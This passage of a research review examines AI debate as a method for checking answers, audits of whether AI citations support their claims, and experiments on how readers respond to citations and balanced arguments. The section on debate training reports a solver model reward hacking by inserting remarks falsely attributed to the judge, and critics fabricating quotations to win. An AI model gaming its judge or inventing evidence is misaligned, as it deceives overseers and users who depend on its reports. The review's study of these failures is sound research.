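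Judges relied heavily on the critic even when it was wrong. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (here, roughly the share of solutions it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The researchers suspect that much of the benefit comes from the judge "rubber stamping" the critic, despite instructions to check the solution itself. A judge that only copied the critic would have scored 1 and 0, so this one did not always follow it. Some of the gap may also exist because problems that fool a critic are probably harder for the judge too.

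In every pair, the same developer made the judge and the debaters. One reader of the post pointed out that related models may miss the same errors, and the researchers thought this likely.

### Whether this counts as debate

Julian Michael, who had worked on the 2023 experiment with human debaters, objected that the method isn't adversarial. He wrote that "it just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning an AI marker with some extra steps. He thought research on scalable oversight should test debaters who are trying to beat each other. He also worried that macro-F1 favoured debate, because a judge can score higher by splitting its verdicts more evenly between acceptance and rejection, even if it is guessing.

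Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format was collaborative and said they wanted to train models on both kinds of game. They defended the measure by calculating how a judge would score if it guessed at random but accepted solutions as often as the real one did. For the larger Qwen pair on code, random guessing at those rates accounted for only about one point of debate's 14-point lead. Debate also raised plain accuracy compared with consultancy, by about 11 percentage points on the puzzles for both pairs and by 7.6 points on code for the larger Qwen pair. On maths, the gain was 2.5 points for that pair and 5.0 for gpt-oss. The other three differences weren't statistically significant.

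The reply addresses the statistical concern, but Michael is right about the format. The results support adding a second model to check the first, but they don't show that a judge can handle a critic whose goal is to win. Tools that assign opposing sides are closer to the adversarial setting he had in mind.

### Debates that models and people both read

The experiment by Carro and colleagues allows a more direct comparison between models and people, because both judged debates from the same set, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about science and technology. The models answered before and after reading about 200 debates:

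| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.044) and Gemma-3-4B (p < 0.01) were statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, fell from nearly three-quarters to no better than chance. Two other small open models also became less accurate, though not significantly.

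People became more accurate after reading these debates, but remained less accurate than any of the first five models in the table. They started at about 41%, so they had little knowledge to lose. The models mostly knew the answers already, and a debate gives the wrong answer as much space as the right one. Claude Sonnet 4 also became less accurate after consultancy (84.4% to 76.6%), so the drop may simply come from reading a good case for something false.

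In a debate tool, a model's verdict after a debate can therefore be worse than the answer it would have given if asked directly. The tool could easily record both and warn the user when they differ.

Carro and colleagues also tried to give the models prior beliefs by stating a true or false view of the topic in their instructions. Models given a false view rarely recovered from it. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, with accuracy rising from 3.5% to 20.2% after the debate, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. People who began with the false belief more than doubled their accuracy. But a model that changes its answer may be departing from its instructions rather than giving up a belief, so these models are a poor guide to how opinionated users behave.

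Only panels of models whose members differed became more accurate after discussing a debate. The accuracy of seven judges drawn from five models, with different personas, rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The accuracy of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. In panels of three copies, a judge that disagreed with the other two changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority.

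### Training models to win

The 2018 proposal relied on training, but the experiments so far used models without further training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and had no answer key. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted eight times on whether it was correct, and the model's reward was the share of votes that it was. In debate training, the model also acted as a critic, writing a short critique of the solution before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the remaining share of votes.

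Without a critic, the solver model learned to fool the judge. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the reward goes up while the work gets worse. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks falsely attributed to the judge or the critic. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver didn't learn these tricks, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

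The model's peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% after debate training and 72.6% after the baseline. Training with verified rewards, which come from an answer key instead of a judge, reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is modest and comes from four training runs with debate and three without. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy staying near its peak, which matters because nobody would know when to stop training on questions with no answer key.

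Debate training worked only when the critic had a word limit. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on easier maths problems and found that critics learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

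Even with the limit, the critics weren't always honest. One version of their instructions told them to confirm correct solutions, but they attacked them anyway because they were rewarded for attacking. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered, the critic routinely made up quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. An automatic quote check would catch made-up quotations.

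The weakened judge's verdicts stayed more reliable when the solver could answer the critique, but the normal judge gained nothing from the rebuttal. Rebuttals may therefore be more useful to readers who can't check a critic's claims themselves, which would include many users of a debate tool. No one has tested this with people.

### Models that confer on an answer

Researchers also use "debate" for a different method that has no judge. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), several copies of a model answered a question, read each other's answers and revised their own. The method aims to improve the models' answer, and no copy has to defend a side.

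This method has shown little or no advantage over simpler ones. Kenton and colleagues noted in 2024 that other researchers had found it no better on reasoning tasks than a majority vote among the same number of independent answers. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that it beat voting only slightly on average.

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared conferring between copies of a model with self-correction, in which a model revises its own answer without seeing any others. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, the small model Ministral-3-8B was right 24.7% of the time when it answered once, 48.3% after self-correction and 20.7% after conferring. This was the worst result in the experiment, but self-correction also matched or beat conferring for all three models on a set of difficult general-knowledge questions.

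Conferring doesn't seem to make small models better judges either. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had groups of three models discuss whether a solution was correct. No group did better than its strongest member alone, and the best group scored 87.04%, compared with 87.81% for its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a bare verdict of right or wrong gives the models little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread to a model that had the right answer. A tool that has several models confer before giving one answer is closer to this method than to a debate with a judge, so the gains that Elasky and colleagues found with a proposer and a critic can't be assumed to apply to it.

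## Audits of whether AI citations support what they are attached to

The quote check in the reading experiments was simple because each debate concerned one story, and the program had a faithful copy of it. A tool that cites the open web has to find the right page first, and the page it cites may be missing, restricted or irrelevant. Researchers who audit AI citations have found that most links open a page on the right subject, but the page often doesn't support the sentence that cites it.

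### Six checks

Suppose a debater writes that a drug "halved the risk of stroke" and links to a clinical trial. A careful reader would check six things, in this order:

1. The trial exists.
2. The link opens it.
3. The quoted words appear in it.
4. The passage supports the sentence. It wouldn't if strokes halved only among patients under 60.
5. The document is the primary source, and not, for example, the manufacturer's press release about the trial.
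6. The trial fairly represents the evidence. It wouldn't if two larger trials had found no effect.

Software that can retrieve a cited document can usually confirm that the document exists, the link works and the quotation is genuine. A language model can estimate whether the passage supports the sentence that cites it, but it makes enough mistakes that readers should still check anything important. Software can often recognise a statute or court judgment from its web address, but someone may have to read a journal article to learn whether it reports its own data. Whether the citations fairly represent the evidence is hardest to check because it depends on documents the debater didn't cite.

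*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health misinformation, similarly argues that citations, as usually displayed, often show only whether a source exists. Readers also need to know whether the source supports the claim and whether its date, design and population suit their purpose.

### Dead links and invented addresses

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested about 23,000 web addresses cited by ten AI systems, most of them from 2025. A program requested each page and, if the request failed, looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. If there was no copy, it counted the address as invented. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links failed and 3% to 13% were apparently invented, though some of those may have been real pages that the archive never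 saved.

Dead links are the easiest citation problem to fix. The researchers gave three models 435 questions and a link checker to correct their own citations. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another breakdown in the paper is less favourable, with 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links probably invented. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the checker but kept proposing links the checker had already flagged. A debate tool should therefore remove bad links itself instead of relying on the debating model to do so.

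The checker couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. In a larger test of the same three models, most of the pages that blocked the program belonged to academic publishers, although nearly all of these pages opened in an ordinary browser. A rule that favours primary sources would send the checker to these sites more often, so the tool could verify fewer of its best citations.

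A working link does not guarantee that the article supports the chatbot's claim. Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, spent a month asking seven chatbots for Quebec's top five news stories and the exact address of an article on each. According to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* (2026), 311 of the 839 addresses he logged led to an actual article, and only 142, about one in six of all the addresses, led to one that matched the chatbot's summary.

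### Genuine quotations for false claims

Software can prevent misquotation by allowing a model to quote only text that exactly matches a retrieved page. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, used this constraint in GopherCite, a model they trained to find pages through Google Search, answer a question and quote a passage as evidence. Even without the constraint, the model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time after its first stage of training.

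Human raters judged whether each of GopherCite's answers was a reasonable reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the answer was true. The answers met both standards on 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations. When the researchers let GopherCite decline the third of questions where its confidence was lowest, the figures rose to 90% and 80% of the questions it answered.

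GopherCite also answered questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to attract false answers. Raters found 59.3% of its answers reasonable and supported, but only 22.2% true and informative. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Its answers were also true less often than those the original model gave without quotations (22.4% against 31.0%), perhaps partly because the original model gave more uninformative answers, which are more likely to be true.

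Menick and colleagues think the format encourages such mistakes. Hardly any published pages explain that Red Bull doesn't make wings grow, so it is easier to find a quote for the false answer, which the company's slogan appears to support, than for the true one. In a debate tool, the side whose position is easier to quote sources for could have the same advantage.

GopherCite is an old model, and newer ones may avoid this mistake. But better quoting can't solve the problem, because a genuine quotation can still come from a joke, fiction or advertising. The link audits also don't show how often current systems invent quotations, and Rao and colleagues described examples but didn't measure how common they are.

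### Pages that don't support the sentence

Auditors measure citation precision, the share of citations that support their sentence, and citation recall, the share of sentences fully supported by their citations. A system that rarely cites anything can have high precision and low recall.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) used human raters to audit four search engines that write answers with citations. On average, 74.5% of citations supported the sentences they were attached to (precision), with a range of 63.6% to 89.5% across the engines. Citations fully supported 58.7% of Bing Chat's sentences and 67.6% of NeevaAI's (recall). SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit of medical answers by Wu and colleagues, found that answers with working links were not always fully supported, even when the model retrieved documents before answering.

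Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine AI search and research systems in August 2025. Their program split each answer into statements, and GPT-5, which was also one of the models tested, judged which sources supported each statement. Citation accuracy, their equivalent of precision, was 79.1% for GPT-5's deep research mode, which searches at length and writes a report, but only 31.4% for GPT-5 with ordinary web search. GPT-5's judgments agreed only moderately with people's on 100 test cases (correlation 0.62). The paper also gives two figures for Gemini's citation accuracy, 50.3% in a table and 40.3% in the text. Large differences between systems are therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

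More recent models have much the same weakness. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models research questions and write cited reports. A program fetched the cited pages, and a language model judged whether each page was on the right subject and whether it supported the facts attributed to it. These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Link works | Right subject | Supports the facts |
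|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a few links and finds relevant pages could easily conclude that the report is well sourced, even if those pages don't support its claims. Upgrading the model doesn't reliably improve support, since Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored lower on it than their predecessors in the table.

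The scoring was probably harsh. If a link came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every preceding sentence without its own link, so one link meant for a single sentence could count as several failures. The judge also marked uncertain cases as unsupported. The sample may also be small. The paper lists 130 questions, but every model's success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that each may have answered only 30.

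These problems matter less for a second experiment, which used the same scoring throughout and varied how much the models could search. As the limit rose from 2 to 150 uses of the search tools, GPT-5.4's support score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. Onweller and colleagues think the models mixed up facts from different sources when they had too much to read. Longer searches may also have led to longer reports with more sentences per link, which would lower their scores. Either way, a debater that works from a few documents and links each claim separately should be easier to check than one that searches at length.

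### Answers that people scored

Some of the largest audits used human reviewers, who can notice a misleading source that an automatic check would pass. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed answers about the news that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in 14 languages. They found significant problems in 45% of 2,709 answers from the free versions, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*.

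Sourcing was a problem in 31% of the answers. ASIS International reports that the rate was 72% for Gemini and below 25% for each of the other assistants, so the average describes none of them well. Among answers to questions about BBC news, the share with significant problems had fallen to 37%, from 51% in a BBC study published in February 2025. These figures describe products from mid-2025, and error rates can change quickly. The reviewers worked for broadcasters, which have a stake in how AI companies use their journalism.

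In 2026, the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. That figure combines three faults, so it isn't a citation error rate. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error.

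The study also found that 35% of answers about foreign policy cited state-controlled media such as Russia's RT or China's Global Times, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Such a citation could pass every automatic check. Forum AI said the answers with the "strongest-looking citations" were the most likely to contain buried errors. If that holds more widely, readers can't judge an answer's accuracy by how good its citations look.

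BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a test of five chatbots on 250 medical questions. The average reference list was 40% complete, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate one. The researchers wrote the questions to invite bad answers, so ordinary users may see fewer errors.

An answer can be right even when its sourcing is poor. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, and none repeated the main misinformation about the sensitive topics, but the chatbots were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources. A debate tool should therefore treat a claim with a bad citation as unsupported rather than false.

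### Debaters with a side to defend

These audits tested models answering questions, so their error rates may not apply to debaters with assigned sides. A debater has more incentive to overstate what a source supports, particularly when defending the wrong answer, because few passages may support its case. Checking that quotes match the source word for word wouldn't prevent this.

DeepTRACE offers some indirect evidence. Its questions included 168 on controversial topics, some of which favoured one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" It counted an answer as one-sided unless it contained points both for and against. GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers 54.7% of the time, and Copilot's Think Deeper mode did so 94.8% of the time. In one example, GPT-5 gave a one-sided answer to each of two opposite versions of the same question. The wording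 of a question can apparently be enough to make a model select evidence for one side, and an explicit instruction to argue one side should have at least as strong an effect. However, a one-sided answer may still cite its sources accurately.

In the maths experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, a critic trained to win invented quotations. Debate tools might do the same, but the effect may be weaker in practice because most of them only instruct a model to argue, rather than train it to win.

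An opponent might catch some of these abuses. Menick and colleagues suggested in 2022 that an opposing agent could expose a cherry-picked quotation by quoting other evidence against it, but they didn't test the idea. The opponent would have to open the source, find the problem and use some of its limited space to point it out. In the antibody debate, for example, B didn't question A's donor figure.

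Researchers could directly test whether defending an assigned side makes a model's citations less reliable. They could give the model the same questions and documents twice, telling it once to answer neutrally and once to defend a side. Readers who didn't know which instruction the model had received would score its citations for misquotation, missing context and weak evidence. To find out whether opponents help, the researchers could plant a known number of misleading citations in one side's speeches and count how many the other side challenged. They should also count challenges to sound citations, since a debater that objects to everything would catch every error without helping the reader.

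*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) recommends that AI research agents link each key claim to its evidence and show where sources contradict each other. A debate already encourages one model to look for contradictions, but users need the same citation checks to know whether they can trust what it finds.

### When one study is worse than a review

An accurate quotation from a primary source can still mislead. Suppose 20 careful trials test a supplement that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A debater defending the supplement can cite only such a trial, link to the original paper, and quote and describe the result correctly. Menick and colleagues similarly warn about citing a study without mentioning that several others failed to replicate it.

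A systematic review would include the other 19 trials, but a strict primary-source rule would accept the lucky trial and exclude the review. Matching the source to the claim would be better. A debater who says that a particular trial found a benefit should cite that trial, but the claim that the supplement works is about all the trials, so a debater making it should cite a systematic review if a good one exists. Individual trials would still be useful for challenging the review, for example if they are newer or the review misreported them.

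Secondary sources can help AI models as well as readers. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports an experiment in which models checked claims much better when researchers gave them summaries of articles from PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation. Letting the models search the web helped less consistently. The comparison favours the summaries, since a summary of a fact-check may contain the verdict the model is supposed to reach. But a strict primary-source rule would exclude those articles and the work their writers did to find and compare documents.

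Another option is to select sources by the publisher's record. NewsGuard AI, a chatbot from a company that rates news sites, draws on about 12,000 vetted sources and excludes outlets such as Russia Today, according to Straight Arrow. This would prevent some of the citations that Forum AI criticised, but not errors such as a reputable newspaper misreporting a trial, which a primary-source rule is good at avoiding. Menick and colleagues also doubt that any list of trusted sources could cover every claim of interest.

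### Claims that no document settles

Some claims cannot be settled by any document. An AI debater can cite an agency's forecast for the claim that electric cars will outsell petrol cars by 2035, but that is a primary source only for what the agency predicted. The reader still has to decide how much to trust the forecast.

Citations can't settle value judgements. Documents can show what a preschool subsidy costs and how it affects children's test scores, but not whether the improvement is worth more than a tax cut of the same size. Someone could accept every cited fact and still reasonably reject the conclusion.

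Causal claims are hard to check because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. Official statistics may show that crime fell after a new law, but they can't show by themselves that the law was responsible. A study might compare the area with similar places that had no such law, but its estimate then depends on whether those places really were similar. Debaters need to argue about that, because quoting the study's conclusion can't settle it.

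Some plain facts are hard to support with a quotation. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Probably nobody has written this down, and proving it from documents would mean listing every president's occupation. The reader can provisionally accept the claim if the opponent can't produce a counterexample. Menick and colleagues think statistical claims need a stronger procedure. To show that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam", for instance, someone has to count the articles that do or take a proper sample.

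If a tool requires a source for every sentence, its debaters may leave out important considerations that have no source, or attach an official document that makes an opinion look like a finding. A more sensible rule would require citations for factual premises and have debaters label everything else as a forecast, a value judgement or an inference. In a debate about electric cars, debaters would need a source for the emissions from making a battery, but not for how to weigh cleaner city air against the damage from mining, which users would have to decide for themselves.

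## Experiments on what readers do with citations and balanced cases

Even accurate citations in a debate tool help only if users use them well. Experiments suggest that people trust an answer slightly more when it has citations, but seldom look at the sources. Seeing arguments for both sides makes people less likely to accept an AI's answers, whether they are wrong or right. It can also make experts seem more divided than they are.

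### Citations that nobody opens

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated how much they trusted each answer. The answers were up to three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were the top results of a Google search for the answer, while for others they were random pages found for earlier participants, which could be unrelated to the answer.

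On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase with citations is about a sixth of a standard deviation, and the difference between one citation and five could easily be chance. The program added the citations after ChatGPT had written its answer, so the cited answers were no better than the uncited ones. The presence of a citation therefore gave no reason to trust an answer more, though participants had no way of knowing this.

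Ding and colleagues' experiment is reasonable evidence that relevant-looking citations make people trust an answer more, but it only weakly supports their conclusion that random citations do too. In their regression, relevant citations raise trust by 0.39 points and random ones by just 0.13, which may well be chance. Their tests also treat about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten of them, so all the results look more certain than they are.

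Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%. The researchers counted a check whenever someone held the mouse over a citation's number to see the web address. Of the participants who saw five citations per answer, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one. These figures overstate how many people would read a source, because hovering shows only its address.

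Participants gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Checking may have lowered their trust, but they are just as likely to have checked because they already had doubts. More surprisingly, people who checked a random citation didn't become less trusting of later answers. A debater that cites an irrelevant page may therefore lose little credibility, even with users who notice.

People seem to check even less when they search the web in everyday life. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses browsing data that 900 American adults agreed to share. In March 2025, they clicked on a source cited in Google's AI summary in only 1% of their visits to search pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to those pages and 15% of visits to search pages without a summary. The summaries may not have caused all of that difference,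 because Google may show them more often for questions that need only a short answer.

Someone who uses a debate tool to settle a question they care about will probably check citations more often than someone looking up a film's release date. But even if they check ten times as often, they will leave most links unopened, and audits have found that many working links don't support the sentences that cite them. The tool therefore has to check the citations itself. It could also print the relevant passage beside each claim, so that readers can see the evidence without clicking.

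### Passages, explanations and two-sided cases

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) is probably the closest test of whether a debate adds anything beyond the evidence itself. In the study, 80 online workers each judged 20 claims, half of them true. Other workers had written the claims from Wikipedia articles and tried to make them hard to check.

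The experiment had five groups of 16 people. The first saw only the claims. The second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had selected for each claim. The third saw a short explanation by GPT-3.5 of why the claim was true or false. The fourth saw two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The fifth saw the paragraphs and the single explanation. GPT-3.5 based all its explanations on the same paragraphs, and its single explanation gave the right answer for 78% of the claims.

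The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly, depending on whether the single explanation was right about them:

| What people saw | Single explanation right | Single explanation wrong | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 73% |
| Single explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | about 69% |
| Passages and single explanation | 87% | 43% | about 77% |

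The last two overall figures are estimates based on the 78% accuracy of the single explanation.

On average, the single explanation was as useful as the passages, and it took people about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But people relied on it even when it was wrong, and in those cases they were right only 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Many said they knew nothing about the topic, or that the explanation looked convincing because it quoted the passages.

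Explanations for both sides reduced this over-reliance, raising accuracy on those claims from 35% to 56% (p = 0.009), but accuracy fell from 87% to 73% on the claims that the single explanation had got right (p = 0.008). At these rates, readers are more accurate overall with the single explanation if the AI is right more than 60% of the time. The COVID-19 debates involved a similar trade-off.

Two-sided explanations had no clear advantage over the passages. People who read them did slightly worse on claims that the single explanation got right and slightly better on those it got wrong, but neither difference was significant. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, because each group was small and the results for wrong explanations come from only about 70 judgements per group.

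One claim illustrates why two opposing arguments may be less useful than the source. It said that Joe Torre, who managed the New York Yankees, ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager, but he ranked fifth. The explanation arguing "false" gave the correct rank, while the one arguing "true" attributed third place to Wikipedia. Readers in this group saw two contradictory accounts of the same evidence but couldn't check the evidence itself. If the rules had required a verified quote for the ranking, the side arguing "true" would probably have had nothing to quote.

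When Si and colleagues asked people how they had decided between the two explanations, 42% of the replies were about which side was more convincing. Another 27% said that both sides had reached the same answer. The sides agreed because GPT-3.5 sometimes argued for the answer it would have given on its own instead of the one it was assigned, and this agreement was a useful hint. A model that follows instructions better would remove the hint and might make the two-sided version less helpful.

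The group given both the passages and the single explanation saw the version most like an ordinary AI answer with citations. The explanation cited the passages, which were on the same screen, and people spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, so they probably read at least some of the passages. Yet even with this evidence in front of them, they were right only 43% of the time when the explanation was wrong. In the same cases, people who saw only the explanation were right 35% of the time and people who saw only the passages were right 54% of the time, but neither figure is significantly different from 43%. When people who saw both correctly overruled the explanation, they mostly relied on the passages.

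No group saw both sides' explanations together with the passages, which is roughly what a debate with verified quotes provides. The two explanations also didn't respond to each other, and GPT-3.5 is weak by current standards. A modern debate with quotations might therefore do better than the passages alone. Still, this experiment suggests that a designer who could show users only the explanations or only the passages should choose the passages.

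### Persuasion by the number of claims

A sourcing rule encourages debaters to fill their speeches with facts. Experiments on political persuasion suggest that people respond strongly to the number of facts in an argument and much less to whether those facts are true.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), almost 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom each chatted about a political issue with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them to accept a particular position. The researchers measured people's agreement with that position on a scale from 0 to 100 and calculated how much higher it was than a control group's.

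Offering facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight strategies that the researchers gave the models. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies from research on human persuasion, including one that framed the issue in moral terms, did worse than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

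Accuracy fell as the models made more claims. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With the other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. A language model with web search did most of the fact-checking, but its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (correlation 0.84).

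The errors probably didn't make the models more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate ones had a greater effect. Instructing one model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive either, but the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether fabrication makes a model more persuasive.

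*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues and spent about eight hours on paid research. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, an AI model raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

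The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and replied almost instantly. When the researchers limited a model to messages of about 55 words and made it wait about a minute and a half before each reply, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. It was then no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

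People were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how much people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. The more claims people heard, the more they felt they had learned, whether the claims were accurate or not.

All these persuaders worked without an opponent, so the results may not apply to debates. An opposing model can write just as fast and can point out a false claim that the user would miss. If both sides make the same number of claims, their effects may largely cancel out. But an opponent with limited space can't answer 37 claims. The number of sources may also matter, even when each one is genuine. In the one-turn reading experiment, people were more likely to choose an answer when it came with more quotations.

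Word limits should reduce this problem. In the COVID-19 debates, each side had about 600 words over three rounds. In the persuasion experiment, the unrestricted models wrote about 1,900 words per conversation and the restricted ones about 350. A typical debater is therefore closer in length to the restricted models, which did no better than people. Reading a finished debate may also be less persuasive than chatting with a debater. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation moved opinion 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model.

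Persuasion on these issues isn't the same as error, since a policy can't be true or false. The AI models' effect also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People's inability to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones is more worrying for a debate tool. A user who ignores the citations will depend on the opponent, or on the tool's own checks, to find false claims.

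### Balanced cases and the state of expert opinion

In a debate where each side cites three studies, a reader may think the evidence is evenly divided even if the full literature is split 17 to 3. Readers of balanced news articles seem to make this kind of mistake.

In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles. One presented claims for and against the discredited idea that vaccines cause autism, one presented only the claims for it, one presented only the claims against it, and one covered an unrelated topic. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. The statistical analysis suggested that this belief about experts explained the link between the article and readers' uncertainty. A similar experiment with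 320 students, *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), found that balanced coverage also made people less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children.

These readers had no other information about what experts think. In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether giving people an exact count would prevent the mistake. In his first three experiments, people saw how many critics had given a film a positive, mixed or negative review, and then estimated its overall score. Some also read a line from the most positive review and one from the most negative.

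People who read the two opposing lines distinguished less sharply between films that critics agreed were good and films that divided them. In the first experiment, the practical effect was very small, since the average estimate for the good films was 88.4 with the lines and 90.0 without. The loss of sharpness was 0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations in the first two experiments and 0.59 in the third, where people had to rate each line before estimating the score. Koehler suggests that balance has more influence when people attend more to the opposing comments. If so, a debate may be riskier than a news article, because a debate consists almost entirely of opposing comments.

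A fourth experiment used the opinions of a panel of economists. The 393 participants saw what percentage of the panel agreed with a statement, disagreed with it or was uncertain. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy rules for cars, and only 2% disagreed. Some participants also read one comment from each side, and knew the comments had been chosen that way.

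On issues where the economists largely agreed, the comments made people perceive less agreement and made them less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on issues that divided the economists. The effect was again small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in perceived agreement, and was about the same whether the percentages came before or after the comments.

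This means that a line such as "17 for, 3 against" above a debate probably wouldn't fully correct the impression of an even split, but it could still help a lot. Koehler had no group that read the comments without the numbers, so his experiments can't show how much the numbers helped. Earlier experiments that he reviews found that information about the weight of evidence reduced the effect of false balance, though vague statements didn't always remove it. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes research in which a statement emphasising the expert consensus reduced the weight readers gave to people who deny climate change.

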